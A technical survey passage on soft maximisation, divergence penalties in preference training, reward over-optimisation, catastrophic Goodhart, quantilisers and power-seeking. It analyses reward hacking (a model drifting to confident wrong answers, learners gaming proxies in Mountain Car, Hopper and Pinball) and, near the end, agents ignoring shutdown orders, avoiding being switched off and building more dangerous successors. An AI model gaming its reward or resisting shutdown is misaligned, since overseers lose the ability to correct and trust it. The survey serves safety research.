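An agent may also be wrong about the effects of its actions. Eysenbach and Levine treat such an error as a change in reward. Suppose a transition has probability p in training and p̃ afterwards. The expected return under the new dynamics equals the average return under the old ones, with each episode's return weighted by the product of p̃/p over its transitions. After taking logarithms, each transition contributes −log(p/p̃), which acts like a deduction from the reward, so the earlier argument applies.

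The resulting bound has demanding conditions. To protect its performance on a reward r, the agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward, which for an episode of T steps is

(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state.

All rewards must be positive, and the agent needs to know how random each transition is, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The bound is also loose, because it replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. Rewards of 1 and 9 average 5, but their average logarithm corresponds to a reward of only 3.

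The set of permitted changes grows with the policy's entropy, but it leaves out cases one would expect it to include. In one of their worked examples, the next state follows a normal distribution, and they calculate that the penalty on the adversary is infinite unless it makes the transitions noisier. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a steady push in one direction that leaves the noise unchanged, or even the dynamics on which the agent trained. They also warn that the result may not extend to the sets of errors engineers more commonly use.

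### Tests on simulated robots

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle across roughly the middle of the direct path. An agent trained with β = 100 had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while one trained with the same code at β = 100,000 almost always hit it.

In another test, the puck was moved partway through an episode. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained with the most entropy coped with large displacements. In a third test, an agent had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the hole position where the agent did worst. Both soft and standard agents succeeded almost every time after small shifts. After shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, only the soft agent still succeeded, and after larger shifts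 neither did.

Making a policy soft also differs from adding noise to it. In a navigation task, the soft agent moved with precision near high-penalty areas and more randomly where mistakes were harmless. It often avoided a new obstacle that always stopped the standard agent. Adding the same amount of noise to every action of the standard agent also got it past the obstacle, but sent it into the high-penalty areas.

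In tests that changed the masses of simulated robots, soft agents with a high entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness, averaged over five training runs.

One of their tests provides much weaker evidence. They evaluated agents on the worst-case reward r − log π and found that only the soft agents did well. Averaged over the agent's actions, this reward equals expected reward plus entropy, the kind of objective the soft agents had trained on. The result confirms that training worked, but doesn't show that the agents can handle an independent error.

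The result of the obstacle test also depends on where the obstacle is. Suppose one of four equally good routes is blocked. An agent that picks a route at random succeeds 75% of the time, whichever route is blocked. An agent that always takes the same route fails if that route is blocked and succeeds otherwise. If each route is equally likely to be blocked, both agents succeed 75% of the time on average. Random choice helps when obstacles tend to appear on the favourite route, or when the agent can try again.

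### Caution and trust

We can model doubts about the environment more directly with the separate inverse temperature for chance, β′. Where the environment determines the next state, the agent uses the value

(1/β′) log Σ P(s′) exp(β′ V(s′)).

As before, β′ = 0 gives the ordinary average, while a positive β′ gives more weight to good outcomes and a negative β′ to bad ones. Ortega and colleagues use β′ to model both a lack of evidence about the environment and uncertainty about other agents' intentions, so it represents how far the agent trusts its environment.

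Ortega and Lee explain that one formula can cover all these cases because planning depends only on how the possible outcomes of a move contribute to the agent's value, not on whether the agent or the environment makes the move.

A negative β′ can be interpreted adversarially, like a KL penalty. The value above is the lowest that an adversary can achieve by replacing the probabilities P with any distribution q, when KL(q‖P)/|β′| is added to the agent's expected reward. For an action that yields 6 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the adversary at β′ = −0.1 lowers the probability of the 6 from 50% to 35%. This reduces the average to 2.13, and the KL term adds 0.43, so the action is worth 2.56, compared with the earlier 3.44 at β′ = 0.1.

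The cautious value also guarantees that, if the true probabilities are q, the real average is at least the cautious value minus KL(q‖P)/|β′|. For example, if the true probability of the 6 is 40%, the guaranteed minimum is 2.36 and the real average is 2.40.

This caution is separate from softness in the agent's own choices. If the alternative to the gamble is a sure 2.6, an agent with β′ = −0.1 can take the sure reward every time. An agent with β = 1 and β′ = 0 values the gamble at 3 and so takes it 60% of the time. It takes the sure reward the other 40% of the time only because its choices are soft, and it would choose a gamble worth 2.6 over a sure 3 just as often. This is a good reason to keep the two parameters separate, as Grau-Moya and colleagues do.

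### When the adversary moves

Random choice protects an agent only if the adversary has to act before it sees which action the agent takes. In the reward game, the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If it could wait and deduct 1.10 from the reward for whichever action the agent took, the softmax policy at β = 1 would get 1.54 on average, and a hard maximiser would get 1.90. In an MDP, the environment responds after the action, so a cautious agent can handle the response by valuing actions differently and then maximising.

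A mistake in a reward function usually exists before the agent acts, so it meets this condition. But most such mistakes don't target the agent's policy as an adversary would, unless optimisation leads the agent to the actions whose rewards are most overestimated.

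## Does a divergence penalty protect against a wrong objective?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, the measure is usually a proxy objective, a reward that the agent optimises in place of the one its designer intended. The designer can add a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its default behaviour. The adversarial guarantee for this penalty covers only a narrow set of errors in the proxy, so how well the penalty works in practice depends on the kind of errors the proxy has.

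### The optimiser's curse

Goodhart's law can apply even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 3.24 on average. An agent tends to overrate the option that looks best because an option is more likely to look best when it is overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

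Suppose the true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate of the option a hard maximiser picks averages 4.58, but its true value averages only 2.29. With very many options, a softmax agent at β = 1 picks options whose estimates average 2 and whose true values average 1. Weighting a normal distribution with variance 1 by exp(βx) raises its mean by β, and softmax weights both the true values and the errors in this way.

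The soft agent selects less strongly for high estimates, so it overrates its choice by 1, compared with 2.29 for the hard maximiser, but it also gets less than half as much true value. It doesn't correct the estimates, so half of its estimate for the chosen option is still error, as for the hard maximiser.

Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates. The agent multiplies each one by the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of values and errors, which is one half here. The option that looks best then has an average estimate of 2.29, which matches its average true value. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the agent makes the same choice but predicts its value more accurately. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with an error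 variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second option becomes the better one. Softmax on the original estimates, at a temperature of 1, would choose the first option 2.7 times as often as the second.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a general version of this fact in a proof. If the proxy for each option is its expected true reward given the data, any policy based on those data earns on average exactly what the proxy predicts, however hard it optimises. Hard maximisation is then the best policy, and a penalty only lowers the expected reward. But computing such a proxy requires the right probabilities for values and errors. Designers rarely have these, and a divergence penalty is a substitute for knowing them.

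### Training a language model on a learned reward

Training language models from human feedback, the best-known use of a KL penalty, usually has three steps:

1. Developers start with a reference model π₀, which already gives reasonable answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model r̂ to these comparisons, assuming that people choose between the two answers by softmax with β = 1 (the Bradley–Terry model).
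3. Developers train the language model to maximise E[r̂] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

The optimum is again the softmax policy π₀(a) exp(β r̂(a)) / Z. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty should keep the model among the kinds of answers that people compared, where the reward model is most accurate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It solves the softmax formula for the reward, which gives (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) plus a constant, and fits this expression to the comparisons. The constant cancels because only differences in reward matter.

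The formula treats errors in the learned reward the same way as the rest of it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that the optimal policy shifts exponentially towards both.

For example, suppose a reward model gives 0.4 for a correct answer and 0.6 for a confident tone. The reference model produces a correct answer in a plain tone 60% of the time, a wrong answer in a plain tone 35% of the time, and a wrong answer in a confident tone 5% of the time. Under the reference model, the reward's correlation with correctness is 0.79, so it seems like a good guide. The table shows the optimal policy for each β.

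| β | correct | wrong but confident | average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 77% | 14% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 61% | 38% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 0.56 | 2.08 |
| infinity | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 3.00 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, but accuracy rises and then falls. At first the model mostly replaces plain wrong answers with correct ones. Once few plain wrong answers remain, it can only gain reward by replacing correct answers with confident wrong ones. A KL penalty helps here only if the designer chooses a suitable β, and the designer can't tell from the proxy reward where to stop.

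### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise a reward without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The agent described earlier, which draws options until it is interrupted, chooses in the same way.

To find its divergence from the reference model, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density, and since log u averages −1/n,

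KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats if ties practically never happen, and slightly less otherwise. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 answers and 8.01 for 8,192. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, while a softmax policy with the same divergence scores 1.92 standard deviations above average.

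Two policies with the same divergence from the reference policy can differ in how often they give rare answers. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so with 16 draws, a one-in-a-million answer has a probability of at most 0.0016%. A softmax policy with the same divergence may give that answer far more often.

### Over-optimisation curves

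In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true reward changes with divergence. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell.

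"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the gain in gold reward from best-of-n sampling as d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

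Later work also found over-optimisation. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) reports that the gap between proxy and gold scores widens with n on two datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves for DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, so over-optimisation can occur even without a separate reward model.

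Developers can look for the turning point by training two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, then optimising against one and using the other as a check, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates. This can reveal errors specific to one half, but if raters favour a confident tone in both halves, both models will reward it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore also recommends fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

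Aouad and colleagues studied how far the available data justify moving from the reference model. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). To see this, apply the free energy bound at an inverse temperature t, which gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest.

The data impose a second limit. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), so the useful divergence is about log(pM). A hundred times as much data raises it by only about 4.6 nats.

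They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth but barely separate the first two curves. The advantage of √log M was clearer for larger proxies.

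The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with softmax weights over the same pool of answers. They didn't train a language model against the proxies or use human judgements, so the rule is still untested in the setting where developers would most like to use it.

### When the error has heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can work at all. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on the tail of X under the reference model, that is, on how often the model produces outputs with extreme values of X. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential in t. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

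Suppose first that V and X have light tails and are independent, and that V has no upper limit. The softmax policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(βV) exp(βX). Because V and X are independent, the first factor changes the distribution of V exactly as if there were no error. The average true value therefore grows without limit as β rises, as in the example with normal errors. (For the softmax policy to exist at every β, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.)

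A heavy tail allows a different strategy. Suppose the reference model produces some answer once in a million attempts, and a new policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

That is a tiny penalty for making an answer 10,000 times as likely, and it is the same whether the answer's proxy reward is 10 or 10 billion. If the reward is large enough, the policy's average proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount.

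The general proof uses a reward threshold t. Moving probability c/t onto outcomes with rewards above t raises the average reward by about c or more. The table shows the resulting divergence for c = 10. The probability that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−x) in the light-tailed case.

| threshold t | probability above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
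|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy shifts probability towards rarer and more extreme outcomes. This does not happen with a light tail, because the outcomes become rare too quickly as they get more extreme.

Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models. Each choice of token fully determines the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can produce any distribution over texts. They prove that if the true value V has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence can hardly raise the average of V. So when only the error has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward at negligible divergence with almost no gain in true value, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

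The same problem affects an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold, so it isn't specific to KL divergence. If the errors are independent and light-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. With heavy enough tails, that average falls back to the reference model's, because the sum of true value and error is then most likely to be extreme when the error alone is extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

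The theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that these policies are not the only optimum, and that reward and divergence would more likely grow together during training. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed target, because the model can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, which may make its ordinary answers worse.

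### Do reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores for generated text looked roughly normally distributed, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random text was ambiguous.

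Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart would require the reverse, a large gain in reward for little divergence. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible text, and two small models from that period may not represent later ones.

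If tails are light, the falling rewards that Gao and colleagues found need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value. This happens in the example with confident answers, where rewards never exceed 0.6 and so have no heavy tail, but accuracy still falls to zero because the highest-scoring errors occur in wrong answers. Limiting the range of the reward therefore prevents catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary over-optimisation. It can also create a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

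Unbiased errors don't solve this either. Kwa and colleagues let the true value V be normal with variance 1, and add a normal error with variance 4 only when V is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero for every V, but nearly all extreme proxy rewards come from options in that range. Kwa and colleagues say the average of V tends to 0 as the proxy-reward threshold rises, but it tends to 1, because options near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, more optimisation soon stops helping.

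### Chi-squared penalties

The main proposed alternative to a KL penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(a)²/q(a) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of p(a)/q(a), while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The policy that produces a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 1% of the probability above a threshold of 1,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and raising the threshold increases the divergence further.

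If the policy changes from q to p and the chi-squared divergence χ² between them is small, the average of any quantity X with finite variance under q can increase only slightly, even if X has a heavy tail. The change in the average is Σ q(a) (p(a)/q(a) − 1)(X(a) − μ), where μ is the average of X under q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of X under q.

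Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on this kind of bound. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, the proxy is r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Applying the bound to the error gives

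true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

In the example with confident answers, r is 0.79. At β = 4, the formula guarantees that at least 73% of answers are correct, and the actual figure is 77%. At β = 20, the guarantee falls to 14% and the actual figure to 18%.

Penalising chi-squared divergence also changes which answers the policy favours. The optimal ratio p(a)/π₀(a) rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and is zero when the reward is low enough. With the right penalty strength, the policy in the example gives correct answers 89% of the time and confident wrong ones 11% of the time. A softmax policy with the same average proxy reward is correct only 76% of the time. But if the chi-squared penalty is weak enough, the policy again gives only confident wrong answers.

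Huang and colleagues derive the same penalty from the limits of the data. If a reward model has an average squared error of ε² on the reference model's answers, then by the same inequality its average error on a new policy's answers is at most ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. A small divergence therefore limits how much the reward model's error can grow. No similar bound holds for KL divergence, since a policy can have a small KL divergence and still rely on answers that the data hardly cover.

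χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π(a)/π₀(a) with z + log z, which amounts to using both the KL and χ² penalties. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 10, the ratio can reach about 22,000 under a KL penalty alone, but only roughly 11 under the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any given policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons and C is the average of that policy's ratio π(a)/π₀(a). The model can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee requires a well-chosen β and a model flexible enough to represent the optimum. It also requires that people's preferences come from a single underlying reward, and the paper proves that no method can give the same kind of guarantee without some such condition on preferences.

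In one of their examples, the reference model takes a safe action worth 0.5 half of the time. With n = 100 comparisons, it takes each of two rare actions 0.5% of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The rest of the time it takes a fourth action, also worth 0. The comparisons may well include neither rare action, so the reward model can mistake the rare worthless action for the best. Under a KL penalty with β = 9.2, softmax then takes that action as often as the safe one, and no β gives the safe action a probability above about 83%. A chi-squared penalty with β = 9.2 gives the safe action 97% and the rare worthless action 3%.

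### Experiments with stronger penalties

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by using each to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| β | passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
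| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With standard settings, the difference is within the margin of error, but χPO fails much less badly when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long. This is partly because its penalty is stronger in effect, keeping the model closer to the reference model at the same β. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to preference data with corrupted or private labels.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. Small changes in actions can together lead a policy to very different states, which a penalty on actions alone may miss. Occupancy penalties gave higher true reward in all four settings. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive than KL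 penalties to the choice of penalty strength and often gave higher true reward.

That strength is difficult to choose in advance. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the theoretical value is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). But calculating r requires measuring the true reward on a sample of behaviour, and designers use a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure.

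Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the wider Rényi family, whose member of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They prove that such penalties limit the reward a policy can gain from a class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, higher-order penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. They created the heavy tails themselves, by transforming rewards or attacking the reward model with chosen tokens, so the results support the remedy but don't show how common heavy tails are in practice. They cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence of heavy-tailed reward-model scores, but those measurements mostly pointed to light tails.

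Their results also apply to best-of-n sampling at inference, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the probability of a reward above x falls like exp(−√x), the highest of n rewards grows roughly with (log n)². Going from 100 to 10,000 answers then roughly quadruples the highest reward, whereas with normally distributed rewards it rises by only about half. A high best-of-n score may therefore reflect the heavy tail of the proxy reward more than the quality of the answer.

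A KL penalty makes good but rare behaviour harder to learn, and a chi-squared penalty makes it much harder. Raising a success rate from one in 1,000 to 50% takes a KL divergence of 2.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 249. Neither penalty distinguishes answers that are rare because they exploit the reward model from answers that are rare because the reference model seldom finds the right method.

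## Is a softly maximising agent safer than a maximiser?

A KL or chi-squared penalty discourages an agent from favouring rare actions, but a large enough reward can outweigh either penalty. A designer who doesn't trust the reward can instead put a hard limit on how much more likely any action may become.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with such a limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantiliser ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its reference probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, suggests setting each action's reference probability to the probability that a human would take it. At q = 1 the agent imitates the human, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always choosing the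 best action the human would ever take.

The earlier agent habitually chooses the worthless action 80% of the time and the actions worth 3 and 2 each 10% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 samples from the best half of that distribution, so it chooses the two better actions 20% of the time each and the worthless one 60% of the time. This doubles the expected value from 0.5 to 1. With q = 0.1, it always chooses the action worth 3.

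The safety guarantee has a short proof. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the quantiliser's policy p satisfies p(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and no action does negative harm, then

Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, and the bound holds even when errors in the reward have heavy tails, where a KL penalty can fail.

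Taylor also showed that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. A policy that meets the bound for every possible harm must meet it when a single action does all the harm, so it needs p(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. The quantiliser maximises expected utility under these limits because it gives the best action as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same limit with n in place of 1/q, but achieves lower expected utility. If utilities are normally distributed, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 2.67.

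### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose the reference distribution takes a harmful action once in a million choices, and the agent mistakenly values it 20 units above all the others, which are equally good. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes the harmful action at most once in 10,000 choices. A softmax agent with β = 1 multiplies the action's odds by exp(20), about 485 million, and so takes it 99.8% of the time.

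Lowering β to 0.23 would bring the softmax agent down to the quantiliser's figure, but only for an error of this size.

| how much better the action looks | softmax, β = 1 | softmax, β = 0.23 | quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.01% |

The quantiliser uses values only to rank actions, so overrating an action that already ranks first doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. For the same reason, the quantiliser gains little from an action that really is much better. If the rare action were truly 20 units better, the quantiliser would still take it only once in 10,000 choices.

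### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is a multiple of the reference distribution's own risk, so it is weak if the reference is risky. If people cause a disaster in one of every 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that imitates them may cause one in every 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how a designer would choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A designer can calculate q from a bound on the reference's expected error, but finding that bound requires knowing a good deal about the errors.

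A reference can also be too predictable to be useful. Suppose a very accurate model of a person predicts one action with 99.9% confidence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 must then take that action at least 90% of the time, however much better the alternatives are. Ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly, according to MIRI, when typical actions in the reference have very high or very low expected utility.

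The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, each of which the reference takes 10% of the time. The reference causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts, but a quantiliser that applies q = 0.1 at every step may take all ten every time.

The designer can avoid this by making the agent quantilise once, over complete plans. The harm bound then covers the whole plan, but the agent has little room to improve on the reference. A quantiliser's KL divergence from its reference is at most log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. If that is spread evenly over 100 choices between two actions, the agent can pick the better action at most 61% of the time when the reference picks it 50% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilising agents in many-step problems, but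 it takes the threshold as given and leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

Another worry is that a quantiliser might build a more dangerous agent. A satisficer may well build a maximiser, because a maximiser is very good at reaching any aspiration level. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unusual in its reference. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both points can be true. The bound keeps such a step rare if it was rare in the reference, but a reference based on software engineers, who write optimisers as part of their job, would offer little protection.

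### Tests on misleading rewards

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested whether quantilisers reduce specification gaming, in which an agent gets high scores in ways its designer didn't intend. The paper splits the true reward into a proxy that the agent can see and a hidden part, and uses human demonstrations as the reference. It assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations.

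If the hidden part is never positive, the proxy never understates an action's true reward, and Taylor's bound guarantees that the quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the average true reward is at most 10 below the average proxy reward. If the hidden part can be as high as 1, the guaranteed reward is 9 lower. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, the quantiliser has no guarantee, because a huge hidden benefit in some ordinary demonstrations could offset a huge hidden harm in the top ones, and only exact imitation is safe. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee.

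Carey built three environments to see what happens in practice:

- **Mountain Car:** a car must reach a finish line on a hill as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. A standard reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished.
- **Hopper:** a simulated one-legged robot must move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The learner leaned and fell over.
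- **Video Pinball:** the proxy is the game's score, while the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The learner trapped the ball.

The quantilisers were neural networks trained to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards, so they only approximated the policy the theory describes. They earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three environments. However, they did clearly better than a network that imitated every demonstration only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than that network in the other two environments.

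The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is too strong, because most of the protection came from imitating people, and selecting the best-scoring demonstrations helped in only one of the three environments. The pattern also doesn't match the theory, since Video Pinball is the only environment where the hidden part is never positive and the guarantee applies. The Hopper result also needs checking, because the methods section lists values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

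### Does softmax remove the danger of maximising?

Contributors to online forums on AI alignment have argued over whether the usual worries about maximisers apply to agents that choose by softmax. One side says that a planner's errors grow rapidly the further ahead it looks, so an agent that takes the option with the highest estimated value is mostly choosing options it has overestimated. They conclude that useful agents will have to choose by something like softmax. They also expect small flaws in an agent's goals to matter less, because distant outcomes are so uncertain that the agent will mainly try to keep its options open, whatever its goals are.

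Those who doubt that softmax makes an agent safer give the example of a shutdown order. A very capable agent with a flawed objective expects far more value from ignoring the order than from obeying it. Replacing argmax with softmax makes almost no difference, because the agent still ignores the order with probability close to 1.

Maximising over noisy estimates favours options whose value has been overestimated, as the first side argues. Softmax doesn't correct this bias, known as the optimiser's curse, but Bayesian shrinkage does.

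A single inverse temperature β can't make an agent both precise when little is at stake and hesitant when a lot is. If ignoring an order looks 10 units better than obeying it and β = 1, an agent with no default preference obeys about once in 22,000 times. An agent that obeys 99.99% of the time by default would obey only 31% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the second agent's obedience to 99.97%, but it also makes the agent nearly random in everyday decisions. Between two actions that are equally likely by default and differ by 1 unit, it would pick the better one only 52% of the time.

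This argument assumes that values can differ without limit. If the agent's value estimates for any two actions differ by at most 2 units, a soft maximiser with β = 1 can make no action more than exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as its default does. It then has the same kind of guarantee as a quantiliser, with 7.4 in place of 1/q. But an action's value includes all future reward, so limiting the reward at each step isn't enough for an agent that plans far ahead.

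The claim that uncertain agents keep their options open is not very reassuring either, because being switched off removes all of an agent's options, which gives such an agent a reason to avoid it.

### Power-seeking without maximisation

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising. Its example is a simplified version of Pac-Man in which going left leads to a ghost and death, while going right lets the agent choose between a cherry and an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying has the highest utility in only two of the six possible orders. The table gives the probability that the agent chooses to die.

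| utility of dying | hard maximiser | softmax, β = 1 | softmax, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 51% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 19% |
| average over all six orders | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All three agents favour survival in four of the six orders, and they die equally often on average. Softness makes each choice less certain but doesn't change that average, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities.

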